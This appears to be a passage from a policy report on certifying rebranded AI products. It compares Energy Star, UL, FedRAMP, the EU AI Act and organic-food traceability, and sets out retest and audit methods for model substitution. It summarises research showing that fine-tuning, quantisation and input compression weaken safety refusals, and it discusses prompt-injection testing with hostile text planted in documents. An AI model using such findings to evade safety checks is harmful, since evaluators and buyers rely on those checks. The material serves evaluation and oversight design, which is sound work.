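| Derivative certificate | Moderate: a comparison of the two systems and a partial retest | Moderate, because buyers may assume that the product went through every test | Products with the same model, use and safeguards, and a short list of changes |
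| Fresh evaluation | High: every test, plus new ones if the use is new | Low, if the badge names the tested properties | New uses, missing safeguards and most fine-tuned models |

A plain reference should appear as text, without the badge. The derivative certificate needs more rules, covering who holds it, how far the product may differ from the original and what happens when the original certificate ends. Older schemes have dealt with each of these questions.

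### Energy Star's Brand Owner Policy

Energy Star holds the brand owner, the company whose name the buyer sees, responsible for the label. The EPA set this out in September 2012 in its Brand Owner Policy, Directive 2012-02, which appears in ENERGY STAR's *Third Party Certification Implementation*. The agency signs partnership agreements with brand owners or, in rare cases, with companies that license a brand. A manufacturer that doesn't sell directly to end users cannot become a partner, even if it designed and built the whole product. The brand owner promises that its labelled products meet the efficiency criteria and that it will follow the logo rules.

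The manufacturer may still deal with the certification body on the brand owner's behalf. In that case the certification body must do three things:

1. Establish that the partner really owns or licenses the brand, and that it is in good standing.
2. List the brand owner as the partner responsible for the certification.
3. Get information about the product's availability from the brand owner itself.

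The last of these makes it harder for a manufacturer to certify a product under a brand without the brand owner's knowledge. ENERGY STAR's *Product Brand Owners* page still limits partnership in the same way. Brand owners must also cooperate with later testing, and ENERGY STAR can end its partnership with any that fail to meet their commitments.

An AI scheme should copy the main rule. The white-label vendor writes the advertising and usually the instructions, so it can correct both, and the rule would stop it from blaming the hosting company for the word "certified" on its own website. The ban on manufacturers would make less sense, because a derivative certificate depends on Model M's developer holding a certificate of its own.

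The policy also gives the scheme a responsible company to pursue, but it doesn't establish that the product matches the one an evaluator tested. This limit matters more for AI than for dishwashers, because a brand owner can sign in good faith without knowing that its host removed a filter last week.

### UL's rule for private-label goods

UL deals with that problem by allowing almost no differences between the rebranded product and the original. UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2020) describe "multiple listing", a service for companies that sell another company's certified product under their own name. For example, a chain of shops might sell a manufacturer's certified lamp as its own brand with the UL mark. The chain's lamp may differ from the original only in colour, trim, name, product literature and other features that UL considers superficial.

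Both companies sign a form that appoints one manager to send requests to UL. Applicants complete a table that matches each of the supplier's models to a private-label model (UL, 2019). If UL agrees, it issues a "correlation sheet" that authorises the manufacturer, not the shop, to put the mark on the lamp. The brand pays a set-up fee and an annual fee, and its name appears in UL's online directory. If the original certificate ends for any reason, the listing ends at the same time.

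This gives the shop a listing rather than a certificate, because the terms rule out any product safety certification separate from the original. It is still the closest model for a derivative certificate, and an AI scheme could adopt the joint application, the matching table and the link between the two products' status.

Few AI products would meet the test of superficial difference, though. Even a change of name usually means a change of instructions, since the assistant has to introduce itself to customers. New product literature is a bigger problem because, unlike a new leaflet for a lamp, a web page that describes a general assistant as a recruitment tool changes what buyers do with it, even if every file stays the same. An AI scheme should therefore treat a new description of the product's purpose as a substantial change.

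UL's simple rule on endings is right when someone finds a fault in the original, but it seems harsh when a developer merely retires an old version. A vendor that paid for its own retest would lose its label immediately, despite having done nothing wrong. A scheme could give such vendors a few months to move to the new version.

### FedRAMP and inherited evidence

FedRAMP, the US government programme that assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies, has long dealt with products built in layers, such as one company's software running on another company's computers. FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* requires each layer to have its own authorisation. Software running on an authorised cloud still needs its own authorisation, but it can inherit some of the cloud's security controls, so its assessment need not repeat them. If the cloud has no authorisation, the software company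 must include the infrastructure in its own assessment.

FedRAMP moved that material to its legacy site in June 2026, and its new rules use "certified" instead of "authorized", according to the consultancy Winvale. The principle remains in FedRAMP's current guidance, which tells agencies to reuse a certified service's evidence as far as possible, then decide for themselves about their own use, settings and connections to other systems.

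In FedRAMP's example, a company that has six certified cloud products and adds a seventh may not describe all seven as certified. FedRAMP's *Brand Guidance for Cloud Service Providers* requires the name and logo to match the product named in the assessment documents. Under the general FedRAMP brand policy, monitoring for misuse also covers resellers.

Inheriting controls from an underlying platform can save a lot of work. *Cloud.gov FedRAMP Moderate Authorization Process* explains how agencies can build on Cloud.gov, a government-run hosting platform. Of 323 required controls, the platform handles about 155 and shares another 98 with the agency, which leaves about 70 for the agency alone. Each year, the agency reassesses only the controls it shares or owns.

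AI behaviour is harder to divide in this way. A locked data centre stays locked whatever software runs inside it, but a model's resistance to prompt injection depends on the instructions and tools that a vendor adds. A product built on Model M can inherit facts about the model, such as its version and the digest of its files, but it cannot automatically inherit the 0.8% success rate for prompt injection, because the evaluator measured that rate on the whole configuration.

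### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

For some products, European law will decide who is responsible. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes systems for recruitment, credit assessment and education. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, user or other outside company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

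- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The branding rule applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently, but it is unclear how much this phrase allows. In *Thinking of affixing your logo to an AI system* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers a financial company that puts its logo on somebody else's credit-scoring tool. The firm warns that the company stays liable under the Act whatever its contract says, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is the safer assumption for a vendor, but it is hard to reconcile with the article's wording, which appears to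 let the parties decide who carries out the obligations. The phrase applies only to branding, so a company that changes a system's purpose cannot rely on it.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Under a 2026 amendment, this cooperation includes providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. An evaluator comparing two systems needs all of these, so a voluntary scheme could require the same cooperation by contract.

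The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious developer can put that in its terms and owe the vendor nothing under this paragraph. Another paragraph helps a little by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply general-purpose AI models.

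None of these duties applies to a recruitment product yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "AI Omnibus", entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Model M's certificate will expire five months before the December 2027 date.

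Article 25 also leaves out many rebranded products. A company that rebrands an ordinary customer-service assistant does not trigger it, because such assistants are not normally high-risk. Some vendors in sensitive fields will conclude that their system isn't high-risk either, because the Act exempts certain narrow or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision. The law firm Freshfields notes that these vendors must still register their systems in the EU's database. A vendor could then truthfully advertise its product as "registered in the EU database" even though only the vendor had assessed it.

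The article determines who is responsible for a rebranded high-risk system, but it does not cover voluntary labels. A scheme owner therefore still has to decide whether the new provider may quote the old provider's test result.

### How much a change can alter a result

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give scheme owners good reason not to assume that a test result still holds after a product changes. The largest shifts come from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested general models and versions with extra medical training on dangerous medical questions in ten categories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers 1.6% of the time. A medical version called UltraMedical did so 61.2% of the time, while another medical version of the same Llama model did so only 4.8% of the time. A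 vendor could describe either version as "Llama with medical training", so an evaluator could not tell from that description alone which one they had.

UltraMedical did much better on a different test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from, this time as controllers for a care robot. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, while three other medical families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe than theirs. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments tested different things and may have used different sizes of UltraMedical. Together they suggest that a good result on one safety test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another, and that a retest should measure the properties named on the certificate.

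Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, that the apparent effect of fine-tuning could change with the choice of benchmark and evaluator. They also found that fine-tuned models sometimes answered safety questions with incoherent text. Automated graders judged this text unreliably, so someone should read a sample of the answers.

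Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new training examples are harmless. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), a safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output in 3.33% of cases before fine-tuning on harmless tasks and 32.33% afterwards. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may hold up better. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on school maths problems was enough to weaken safeguards, and in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. A vendor could therefore weaken a model's safeguards without realising it by training on its own bulleted help pages. The paper also found that safety results varied with the random seed, the arbitrary starting number for a training run, so the result of a single run is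 weak evidence.

Vendors may not notice the damage because they mostly check whether the product works well. In tests of image generators, *SPQR* (2025) found that harmful output returned after harmless fine-tuning, while image quality often held steady or improved. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) makes the same point about compression in its title.

The usual form of compression is quantisation, which some hosts use to save money by storing the model at lower precision. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarises research showing that compression generally makes models less safe and less reliable at following instructions, but that the effect is inconsistent. It can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, and moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserves its trustworthiness. A scheme therefore can't rely on a simple rule such as "8-bit is fine". Hosts can also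 compress the customer's text rather than the model. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that this substantially reduced refusals of harmful requests across several models. The models still almost never refused safe requests, so ordinary customers would not notice the change.

The experiments here provide less evidence about a vendor's standing instructions, so judging their effect is mostly a matter of common sense. If the instructions tell Model M to read out the full customer record on request, for example, it will probably leak personal data. There is good evidence about a different prompt, the one that tells an automated grader how to judge answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of that prompt with the same grader. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the grader rated harmful ranged from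 13.3% to 37.5%. An evaluator who rewords the grading prompt between the original test and the retest could easily mistake the effect of that change for the effect of the vendor's changes.

Most of these experiments used small models and measured whether they refused harmful requests, but Model M's certificate covers leaks of personal data and prompt injection. The results are therefore a reason to retest Model M, but not a basis for predicting how much its leak rate would change.

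### The change assessment

To find out whether a vendor's changes matter, an evaluator can carry out a change assessment in six steps:

1. **Freeze the product.** The vendor stops making changes and gives the evaluator its full configuration. The hosting company confirms the model version, precision and filters. If nobody can confirm an item, the evaluator treats it as changed.
2. **List the differences.** The evaluator compares the configuration with the original result statement, line by line, including the intended use and the advertising.
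3. **Choose the tests.** For each difference, the evaluator asks which certified properties it could affect and uses the table below. If two rows disagree, the stricter one applies.
4. **Fix the conditions.** Before testing, the evaluator writes down the pass limits, which should be those of the original certificate. It uses the same kinds of attack, the same grader and the same grading prompt. If the original system is still available, it tests both side by side.
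5. **Test the finished product.** The changes have to be in place together, because they can interact. A tool that reads customer records may be safe until new instructions tell the model to be as helpful as possible with them.
6. **Decide and publish.** If the product passes, the brand owner receives a derivative certificate. The register entry links to the original, lists the differences and expires no later than the original does.

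| Change | What could go wrong | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | Little, unless the name also appears in the instructions | None, once the evaluator has confirmed that nothing else changed |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | The model may disclose more or resist attacks less | All certified properties, with fewer attempts than in the original test |
| Tools | The system gains new ways to leak data or cause harm | Leak and prompt-injection tests through each new tool, and a check of its permissions |
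| Retrieval data (documents the system looks up) | Documents may contain personal data or hostile instructions | Tests with invented personal records and hostile text planted in the documents |
| Fine-tuning | Any behaviour may change | All the original tests at full size; repeat them after each further round of training |
| Compression of the model or its input | Results may move in either direction | All certified properties, at the compression level on sale |
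| Removed safeguard | The original pass may have depended on it | Put it back, or evaluate the product afresh without it |
| New use | Properties that nobody tested may now matter most | Fresh evaluation against a standard for that use |

A vendor whose product fails the test can still use a plain reference, but it cannot truthfully say "Example Scheme has not tested this product." The scheme should prefer "Example Scheme does not certify this product" from the start, because that is true both before and after a failed test.

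### The objection from small vendors

Retesting could keep small companies out. Suppose a firm with three employees sells a customer-service assistant to local shops. If each new instruction costs it several thousand pounds in tests, it will give up on the label, leaving the advantage to large developers that certify their own products. Experience with FedRAMP supports this worry, since the programme itself calls its older certification route "lengthy and costly", even though that route let companies inherit controls from the layer below.

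A smaller change to a product can be checked with a smaller test. Model M was tested with 3,000 leak attempts, far more than were needed to show that it met the scheme's limit of 0.5%. By the calculation used for that test, a retest needs 3 / 0.005 = 600 attempts without a leak to show with 95% confidence that the product is below the limit. This is a fifth of the original work, and software can do most of it.

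Smaller tests, however, are more likely to fail good products. Model M let through 0.8% of prompt injections, against a limit of 2%. With 600 attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that a product is below 2% only if at most six attacks succeed. A product as good as Model M would meet that condition about 79% of the time, so roughly one such product in five would fail by chance. With 1,500 attempts, about 99% would pass. Buyers get the same protection either way, so the scheme can let the vendor choose between the cheaper small test and the larger one, as long as the vendor chooses before seeing any results. Otherwise the vendor could keep taking the small test until the product passed.

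Vendors can also share the cost. A hosting company could certify one standard configuration, and the suppliers of fifty shops could join the certificate for a small fee if they change only the name, much as private-label brands do at UL. The evaluator could also approve an instruction template with blanks for the company's name, opening hours and returns policy, after testing it with awkward entries, including some that contain hostile instructions. A vendor could then fill in the blanks without a new assessment.

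These savings answer most of the objection, but they don't help a vendor that wants to rewrite its instructions every week or fine-tune a separate model for each customer. Such vendors could use only a plain reference, which would put them at a disadvantage. However, buyers would learn very little from a badge on a product that changes faster than anyone can test it.

### Two products built on Model M

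Suppose a small company, Parcel Pal, sells Model M to online shops as an assistant for delivery questions. It keeps filter F3, the delivery look-up tool and the 16-bit weights, but changes the name and rewrites the instructions in a friendlier tone. Model M's certificate does not cover this product, because the certificate stops being valid for a copy when its instructions change. According to the table, Parcel Pal needs a retest of both certified properties, but not a new evaluation.

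Say it chooses the longer test and passes. The scheme issues derivative certificate EX-0417-D1 in Parcel Pal's name, valid until 30 June 2027, with this permitted wording:

> Parcel Pal, built on Model M 2.1 with filter F3, passed Example Scheme's tests for personal-data leaks and prompt injection in customer service. This result comes from a partial retest of a certified system and is valid to 30 June 2027 (register no. EX-0417-D1).

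The recruitment vendor, by contrast, cannot get a derivative certificate. The missing filter and the new use each rule it out. Restoring the filter would not be enough, because Example Scheme has no standard for recruitment.

A new evaluation would have to come from a scheme that covers hiring, and its cost would depend partly on how selective the assistant is. Suppose an evaluator wants to show with 95% confidence that the ratio between two groups' pass rates is above HireVue's threshold of 0.8, when the true ratio is 0.93. If the assistant passes about 75% of applicants, the evaluator needs roughly 200 CVs from each group for an 80% chance of succeeding. If the assistant shortlists only 10%, the evaluator needs about 4,900 from each. Collecting that many realistic CVs would cost much more than running them through a model. The vendor's host should also keep the model's compression fixed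 during the evaluation, since *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) links lower precision to the emergence of bias.

If the vendor sells in the EU, it will also become the provider of a high-risk system from 2 December 2027, because it turned a customer-service system into a recruitment tool. The developer would then have to give the vendor documentation and technical access, unless the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The recruitment exclusion on certificate EX-0417 probably isn't enough to rule them out, because the evaluator wrote it. The developer would need to exclude high-risk uses in its own terms.

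Until it has a fresh evaluation, the vendor can use only a plain reference:

> This product runs on Model M 2.1. Example Scheme certified Model M 2.1 with filter F3 for customer service (register no. EX-0417). This product does not include filter F3. Example Scheme does not certify this product for recruitment or any other use.

The vendor may well decide that this would put customers off and print only the first sentence. That is acceptable if that sentence is true, but the vendor has only its host's word that Model M is answering the requests.

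## Tracing a label through the chain of sellers

Nobody can tell from the recruitment assistant's answers whether its host runs Model M. Buyers of organic food have the same problem, because an organic soybean looks like any other soybean. Economists call such products credence goods because buyers cannot easily check the promised quality, even after using them. Doug Moyer, a food-fraud researcher at Michigan State University, says in The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* that a market is "ripe for fraud" whenever consumers cannot verify a claim about origin for themselves.

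Laboratory tests can find a forbidden pesticide, but a clean sample does not prove that the farmer followed the organic rules. Statistical tests of an AI service have similar limits, so someone also has to check the records of who bought what from whom.

### The US organic label

Under the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) sets the organic standard, controls the seal and accredits certifiers. The USDA thus acts as the scheme owner, and the certifiers act as certification bodies. Certifiers inspect each business at least once a year and can suspend or revoke its certificate. They must record a suspension in a public database within three business days. The Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025) reports 47,566 certified businesses and a maximum civil penalty of $22,392 per violation.

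Until 2024, many businesses in the middle of the organic supply chain did not need a certificate. USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) describes how corn could reach an organic egg farm through such businesses. An uncertified trader buys the corn from a certified farm and keeps it in an uncertified warehouse. An uncertified broker then arranges its sale to a certified grain supplier, and neither the trader nor the supplier learns who the other is. The supplier mixes the corn with imports and sells it to a feed maker, whose feed goes to a certified egg farm. Inspectors visited the farms at both ends but had no routine access to the trader or the broker.

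An AI label has the same gap if the scheme checks the developer and the brand owner but not the host between them.

### How ordinary grain became organic

In May 2017 The Washington Post exposed three shipments of corn and soybeans, each roughly 16,000 to 21,000 tonnes, that had entered the US as organic. Sales records indicated that uncertified producers around the Black Sea had supplied all three at ordinary prices. One cargo of soybeans went from Ukraine to Turkey to California, and by the time it arrived it had an organic label that added about $4 million to its value, according to the extract in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Massive Imports Of Corn And Soybeans Belie "Organic" Label*. Someone had also fumigated the soybeans with a pesticide that organic rules prohibit. Sellers had distributed about 9,500 tonnes of them, mostly as feed for organic livestock, before the fraud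 came to light.

There had been warning signs. Turkey's exports of organic corn rose from 15,000 tonnes in 2014 to 399,000 in 2016, according to DTN's *Organic Import Fraud* (2017), and organic soybeans sold for about twice the price of ordinary ones. Modern Farmer's *Dirty Feed, Done Dirt Cheap* (2018) reports that an informant gave USDA the names of suspect ships in September 2016 and says officials told him it was too late to investigate. A year later, USDA's inspector general found that the organic programme lacked control over imports and that some products had no documents to prove they were organic, as Clayton (2017) reports in *USDA audit finds National Organic Program had few controls to monitor imports*.

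Uncertified middlemen also committed fraud inside the US. In a South Dakota case, USDA revoked the organic certificates of a business in a fraud ring, but the people responsible continued through new brokerage firms, which needed no certificates. Prosecutors put the false sales at $71 million between 2012 and 2018. The defendant pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 51 months in prison and ordered to repay more than $15 million.

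Randy Constant, a Missouri grain seller, had certified organic fields and told customers that his grain came from them. Much of it came from other growers, or from fields sprayed with unauthorised chemicals. *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, reports that Constant sold more than 11.5 million bushels between 2010 and 2017, over 90% of it falsely marketed as organic. He made many of the sales through a brokerage he owned. In 2016 his sales equalled about 7% of the comparable organic corn grown in the US and 8% of the organic soybeans. He was sentenced to 122 months in prison and had to forfeit more than $120 million. Three Nebraska farmers who supplied him went to prison for between 3 and 24 months.

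A customer who checked Constant's story would have found that the certified fields existed, but would also have needed to check how much grain they could grow. An AI host can mislead its customers in the same way if it has a genuine account for Model M, shows them the contract, and sends only a tenth of their requests to that model.

### The rules that took effect in 2024

USDA published its Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule in January 2023, and businesses had to comply by 19 March 2024. Most of its requirements have a plausible AI counterpart.

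| Organic rule | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Brokers, traders and importers need a certificate. | Hosts, integrators and vendors register with the scheme. |
| Imports need an electronic certificate that gives their origin, quantity and type. | Each supplier signs a monthly statement of the model version, configuration and number of requests. |
| Certified businesses keep a fraud prevention plan that explains how they check suppliers. | Each seller explains how it checks its host and what its software does when Model M is unavailable. |
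| Certifiers inspect at least 5% of their clients unannounced each year. | The scheme calls for some sellers' logs at short notice. |
| Inspectors trace products back to the last certified business. | An auditor follows a sample of requests back to the host. |
| Inspectors compare the quantities a business bought and sold. | An auditor compares the requests a vendor bought and billed. |

Many brokers objected that they never touch the grain and so cannot harm it. USDA replied that a broker controls the paperwork, can tell a warehouse to fumigate or mix a load, and profits from the sale. An AI reseller that says it only passes on access is in the same position, because it decides where the requests go.

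The rule exempts businesses that trade only in sealed, tamper-evident retail packages. A shop can sell a sealed bag of organic flour without a certificate, but a warehouse that stores loose grain needs one. For AI, the closest equivalent to a sealed package is a set of model files that the buyer can check against the digest in the register. A referral agent that sends customers to the developer's own service could also be exempt. An intermediary that provides access through its own API is more like the warehouse, because it can alter what the customer receives.

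USDA considered requiring an import certificate for each shipment, but decided that this would cost more for little extra benefit. Instead, one certificate can cover several shipments over a period, and USDA expected about 15,400 certificates to cover 80,000 shipments a year. A monthly statement from an AI host would have the same weakness as a certificate for several shipments, because it would give a total without showing what happened to any particular request.

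The rule on unannounced inspections probably changed little. Of 49 certifiers that USDA audited in 2018 and 2019, 42 were already making unannounced inspections of 5% of their clients each year. If certifiers chose clients at random, a business could expect such a visit about once in 20 years. Certifiers can choose by risk instead, and the visits may cover only part of a business. An AI scheme can make unannounced checks more often because its checks cost less.

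Tracing works when the records exist. In 2025 California officials complained that organic raspberries from a Mexican trader had tested positive for a prohibited substance. According to USDA's *Organic Insider*, a 2026 enforcement update, investigators traced the problem to a certified grower that had used the same sprayer on non-organic onions and not cleaned it properly. The grower gave up certification of the contaminated fields, and 191 cartons never reached the shops. Nobody seems to have intended fraud, which is a good reason to trace complaints before accusing anyone.

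### Whose name goes on a private-label package

A supermarket's own-brand organic cereal often comes from a factory that shoppers have never heard of. The package must name a certified business and a certifier. A supermarket that only sells sealed packages may be exempt from certification, in which case it has no certifier of its own to name. Commenters on the rule told USDA that showing a brand's name beside its manufacturer's certifier would confuse shoppers, and that products labeled this way might already be on sale.

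USDA asked whether private-label packages should also name the manufacturer. Most commenters wanted this to be optional, because brands often treat their suppliers' names as trade secrets. Some argued that the certifier's name was enough, since the certifier can trace the product to the factory. USDA did not change the labelling rules.

An AI scheme can use the same solution for vendors that do not want rivals to know which host they use. Parcel Pal's badge would carry the scheme's name and certificate number EX-0417-D1, while the scheme kept the host's identity in a confidential file. If a customer complained, the scheme could contact the host directly. The scheme should not let a vendor hide the model as well, because the certificate would then mean very little to a buyer.

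### Has organic fraud fallen?

Based on studies of food fraud, USDA estimated in 2023 that fraud affected 2% of organic products sold in the US. It also estimated that buyers were paying about $109 million a year extra for organic qualities they did not get. It forecast that the rule would cut this fraud by half. On USDA's other assumptions, a cut of about 30% would cover the rule's costs, so the rule could be worthwhile even if the actual cut fell well short of the forecast.

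The strongest evidence of a fall predates the rule. In 2018 and 2019, USDA examined Black Sea farms more closely, partly by comparing their harvests with expected yields. At least 180 businesses, 60% of those certified in the region, lost their certificates. The region's share of US organic grain and oilseed imports, by value, fell from 49% in 2016 to 21% in 2018.

Some of that trade may have changed form. Koory and Storey (2018), in *As organic corn imports into the U.S. drop*, found that U.S. organic corn imports fell from more than 11 million bushels in the first half of 2017 to 4 million in the second, while importers replaced whole corn with cracked corn. A fall in imports of one suspicious product is therefore weak evidence that fraud fell overall, though this doesn't show that the cracked corn was fraudulent.

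The new import certificates have led to some cases. USDA found irregularities in the 2025 data and investigated two companies that import from China. Both had imported goods without certificates and sold them as organic. One, which imported juices and plant extracts, could not show that its goods were organic. It reached a settlement with its certifier, and its supplier was suspended. The other, which imported frozen vegetables, re-exported the goods without certificates.

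Complaints are harder to interpret, because an increase could mean more fraud or more people looking for it. The Congressional Research Service reports that USDA received 732 complaints and inquiries in 2023 and closed 499 cases, some from earlier years. USDA found no violation in 14% of the closed cases, and 60% ended when the business complied voluntarily. Among cases still open, 69% concerned uncertified businesses that made organic claims and 12% concerned fraud. None of these figures measures how much fraud goes unnoticed.

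Enforcement may also have become harder. The National Organic Coalition, an advocacy group, said in *Why NOC Weighed In on USDA's Reorganization Plan* (2025) that the organic programme had lost about a third of its team. In The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Washington Developments Affecting Organic Agriculture*, the coalition's Abby Youngblood credits the rule with more oversight of imports but says challenges remain. Fraud by the 2017 route has probably become riskier, but it is unclear whether total fraud has fallen since March 2024.

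### A mass-balance audit

The comparison of quantities bought and sold is called a mass-balance audit. It rests on simple arithmetic:

> Most a trader can sell as organic = opening stock + organic purchases − closing stock − losses

Suppose a trader starts and ends the year with empty silos, buys 1,000 tonnes of certified organic soybeans and sells 1,400 tonnes as organic. Even if no soybeans were lost along the way, 400 of the tonnes sold have no certified source. At the prices DTN reported in June 2017, selling 400 tonnes of ordinary soybeans as organic would bring in about $130,000 extra.

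The auditor then asks for an explanation. If the trader produces a warehouse receipt for 250 tonnes left over from last year, 150 tonnes remain unexplained. An invoice from a second certified supplier might account for those. The auditor should confirm both documents directly with the warehouse and the supplier.

Matching figures do not prove that the grain is organic, because the trader could have bought all 1,400 tonnes from a farm that sprays its fields. So inspectors also trace purchases back to the farm and compare its sales with what its land could grow. Golbitz suggested the same check for whole countries in a 2018 presentation on organic grain, asking whether some were exporting more than they grew.

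A supplier can also sell the same certified grain twice on paper. If it has 1,000 tonnes and sells 1,000 to each of two traders, both traders' books will balance. Only someone who sees both sales will notice. The 2024 rules therefore require certifiers to share information when they investigate.

### Counting requests instead of tonnes

The same method can expose model substitution. Suppose a vendor bills its customers for 50 million requests to Model M in one month, but its host's invoices show only 30 million. The gap of 20 million is a reason to investigate, though it could have several innocent explanations.

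The commonest may be caching. If thousands of people ask when the returns desk opens, the vendor can store Model M's first answer and reuse it. Those requests never reach the host. The vendor's filters may also block some requests before the model sees them, or the vendor may buy access from a second host. An auditor might end up with a table like this one, in which the figures are invented:

| Item | Requests (millions) | Evidence |
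|---|---|---|
| Billed as Model M | 50 | Customer invoices and the vendor's request log |
| Answered by the first host | 30 | A statement that the host sends directly to the auditor |
| Answered by a second host | 4 | The same from the second host, including the model version |
| Reused from the cache | 11 | Cache log that links each reply to the original answer |
| Blocked before reaching the model | 2 | Filter log |
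| Unexplained | 3 | None |

Perhaps the vendor then discovers that its software switches to a cheaper model whenever Model M is slow, which explains the last 3 million. This is still model substitution, even if the vendor did not know about it. The vendor should correct the bills and either turn off the switching or tell customers when it happens.

Even an innocent explanation such as caching can create a new problem for the label. A cache can safely reuse an answer about opening hours, but reusing "Your parcel is on its way to 14 Mill Lane" for the next customer would leak personal data, which is one of the two things Model M's certificate covers. If the evaluator tested the system without a cache, adding one calls for a change assessment.

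The auditor also has to use the same unit for both counts. When a customer asks about a delivery, the system may call Model M twice, once to request the tracking data and once to write the reply. If every question took two calls, 30 million calls would cover only 15 million questions, leaving a gap of 35 million questions before accounting for any explanations.

A dishonest vendor could fill the gap by sending Model M millions of one-word requests and throwing away the replies. Matching individual requests to the host's records makes this much harder. The vendor's log should record the host's identification number for each call, along with the time, model version and amount of text. After the vendor hands over the log, the auditor picks customer requests at random and asks the host to confirm the details. If 6% of requests went to another model, as in the table, a sample of 50 has about a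 95% chance of including at least one of them. These records don't need to include what the customer wrote.

Two vendors could rely on the same purchase. A company with three brands might also show one invoice for 30 million requests to three different auditors. The host's statement should therefore give a separate total for each certified product.

### Where grain and software differ

A trader cannot sell the same tonne of grain twice without cheating, but a host with a copy of Model M's files can run them as often as it likes. An auditor can therefore compare the host's purchases with its sales only if the host pays the developer for each request.

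The auditor can then try a check like the one on farm yields. Suppose the host claims that Model M wrote 30 million replies in a 30-day month, averaging 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. That is 15 billion tokens, or about 5,800 a second. If the host's machines can run Model M at no more than 3,000 tokens a second, nearly half the output must have come from somewhere else. Speed depends on the software and settings, so the estimate is rough and will catch only large substitutions. Even if the machines have capacity to spare, the host could be using it for another model.

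Software also changes faster than grain, so a host could remove filter F3 on Tuesday and restore it on Thursday, and the monthly totals would still match. An annual inspection would show only whether the filter was in place that day. The log therefore needs to record the configuration with each request, and the host's system should log every change automatically.

The biggest practical difference may be that nobody checks AI requests at a border. Grain ships have to pass through customs, where officials can ask for a certificate before the cargo enters the country, but an AI request can cross several borders in a fraction of a second without being stopped. Large buyers and online marketplaces could do some of the checking by refusing to pay for or list a product without a current certificate number, but a vendor that sells from its own website would avoid the marketplaces.

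USDA can also demand records from businesses that hold no certificate. A private AI scheme has no such power, so it depends on the audit rights in its licence and on each company passing those terms down the chain.

### The cost to small sellers

USDA estimated that 1,985 American businesses would need a certificate for the first time, at about $2,000 each. Traders and brokers would also spend around 40 hours on paperwork in the first year and 30 hours in each later year. USDA put the average cost at less than 1% of annual revenue for each type of business, but a one-person brokerage could still have a hard year. Members of Congress reported that some businesses had to wait for certification, and the Congressional Research Service quotes USDA as having "struggled with the sheer volume" of import certificates. The National Organic Coalition complained in *Organic Advocates Make Their Voices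 Heard* (2026) that USDA had not released two years of funds that help businesses pay for certification.

An AI scheme can keep costs down by having hosts do most of the work. Hosts already count requests for billing, so they can automatically produce a signed monthly statement for each customer. A small vendor would struggle to get this statement by asking, but a scheme can make it a condition of the host's registration. Parcel Pal, with one host and one product, would then need to keep its own log and compare two totals each month. A vendor with five hosts and automatic switching would have far more to do, but its setup could also fail in many more ways.

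USDA exempts farms and handlers with organic sales of $5,000 a year or less from certification, but they may not use the seal. An AI scheme could likewise let very small vendors skip the audits if they use only a plain reference. It should apply the limit to the combined sales of all companies under the same owner, because an AI reseller could otherwise get around the rules by opening new companies, as the South Dakota ring did when it opened new brokerages after losing its certificates.

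## Testing products after they are sold

Records can show that a vendor bought enough of Model M, but only if they are truthful. A scheme owner can also buy the product as an ordinary customer and test it. Retesting certified products after they go on sale is called verification testing, and Energy Star has relied on it since the reform that followed the 2010 sting. With an AI product, a bad result can be hard to interpret.

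### Energy Star's yearly tests

ENERGY STAR requires each certification body to test a share of the models it has certified every year. The minimum is 10% for most kinds of product, including refrigerators and dishwashers, and 5% for a few others, including computers and televisions. The EPA may nominate up to half of the models, and the certification body picks the rest at random. The Congressional Research Service lists the usual reasons for targeting a model: earlier failures, high sales, a referral from a consumer group, or a request from a competitor.

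According to ENERGY STAR (2022), the certification body should try to buy the product from a shop or a retailer's website. It may take a unit from the factory only if buying one is impractical, as with made-to-order machines. An independent laboratory then tests the product. ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products* requires brand owners to pay for the tests. The DOE runs a second, publicly funded testing programme that targets products it has reason to doubt.

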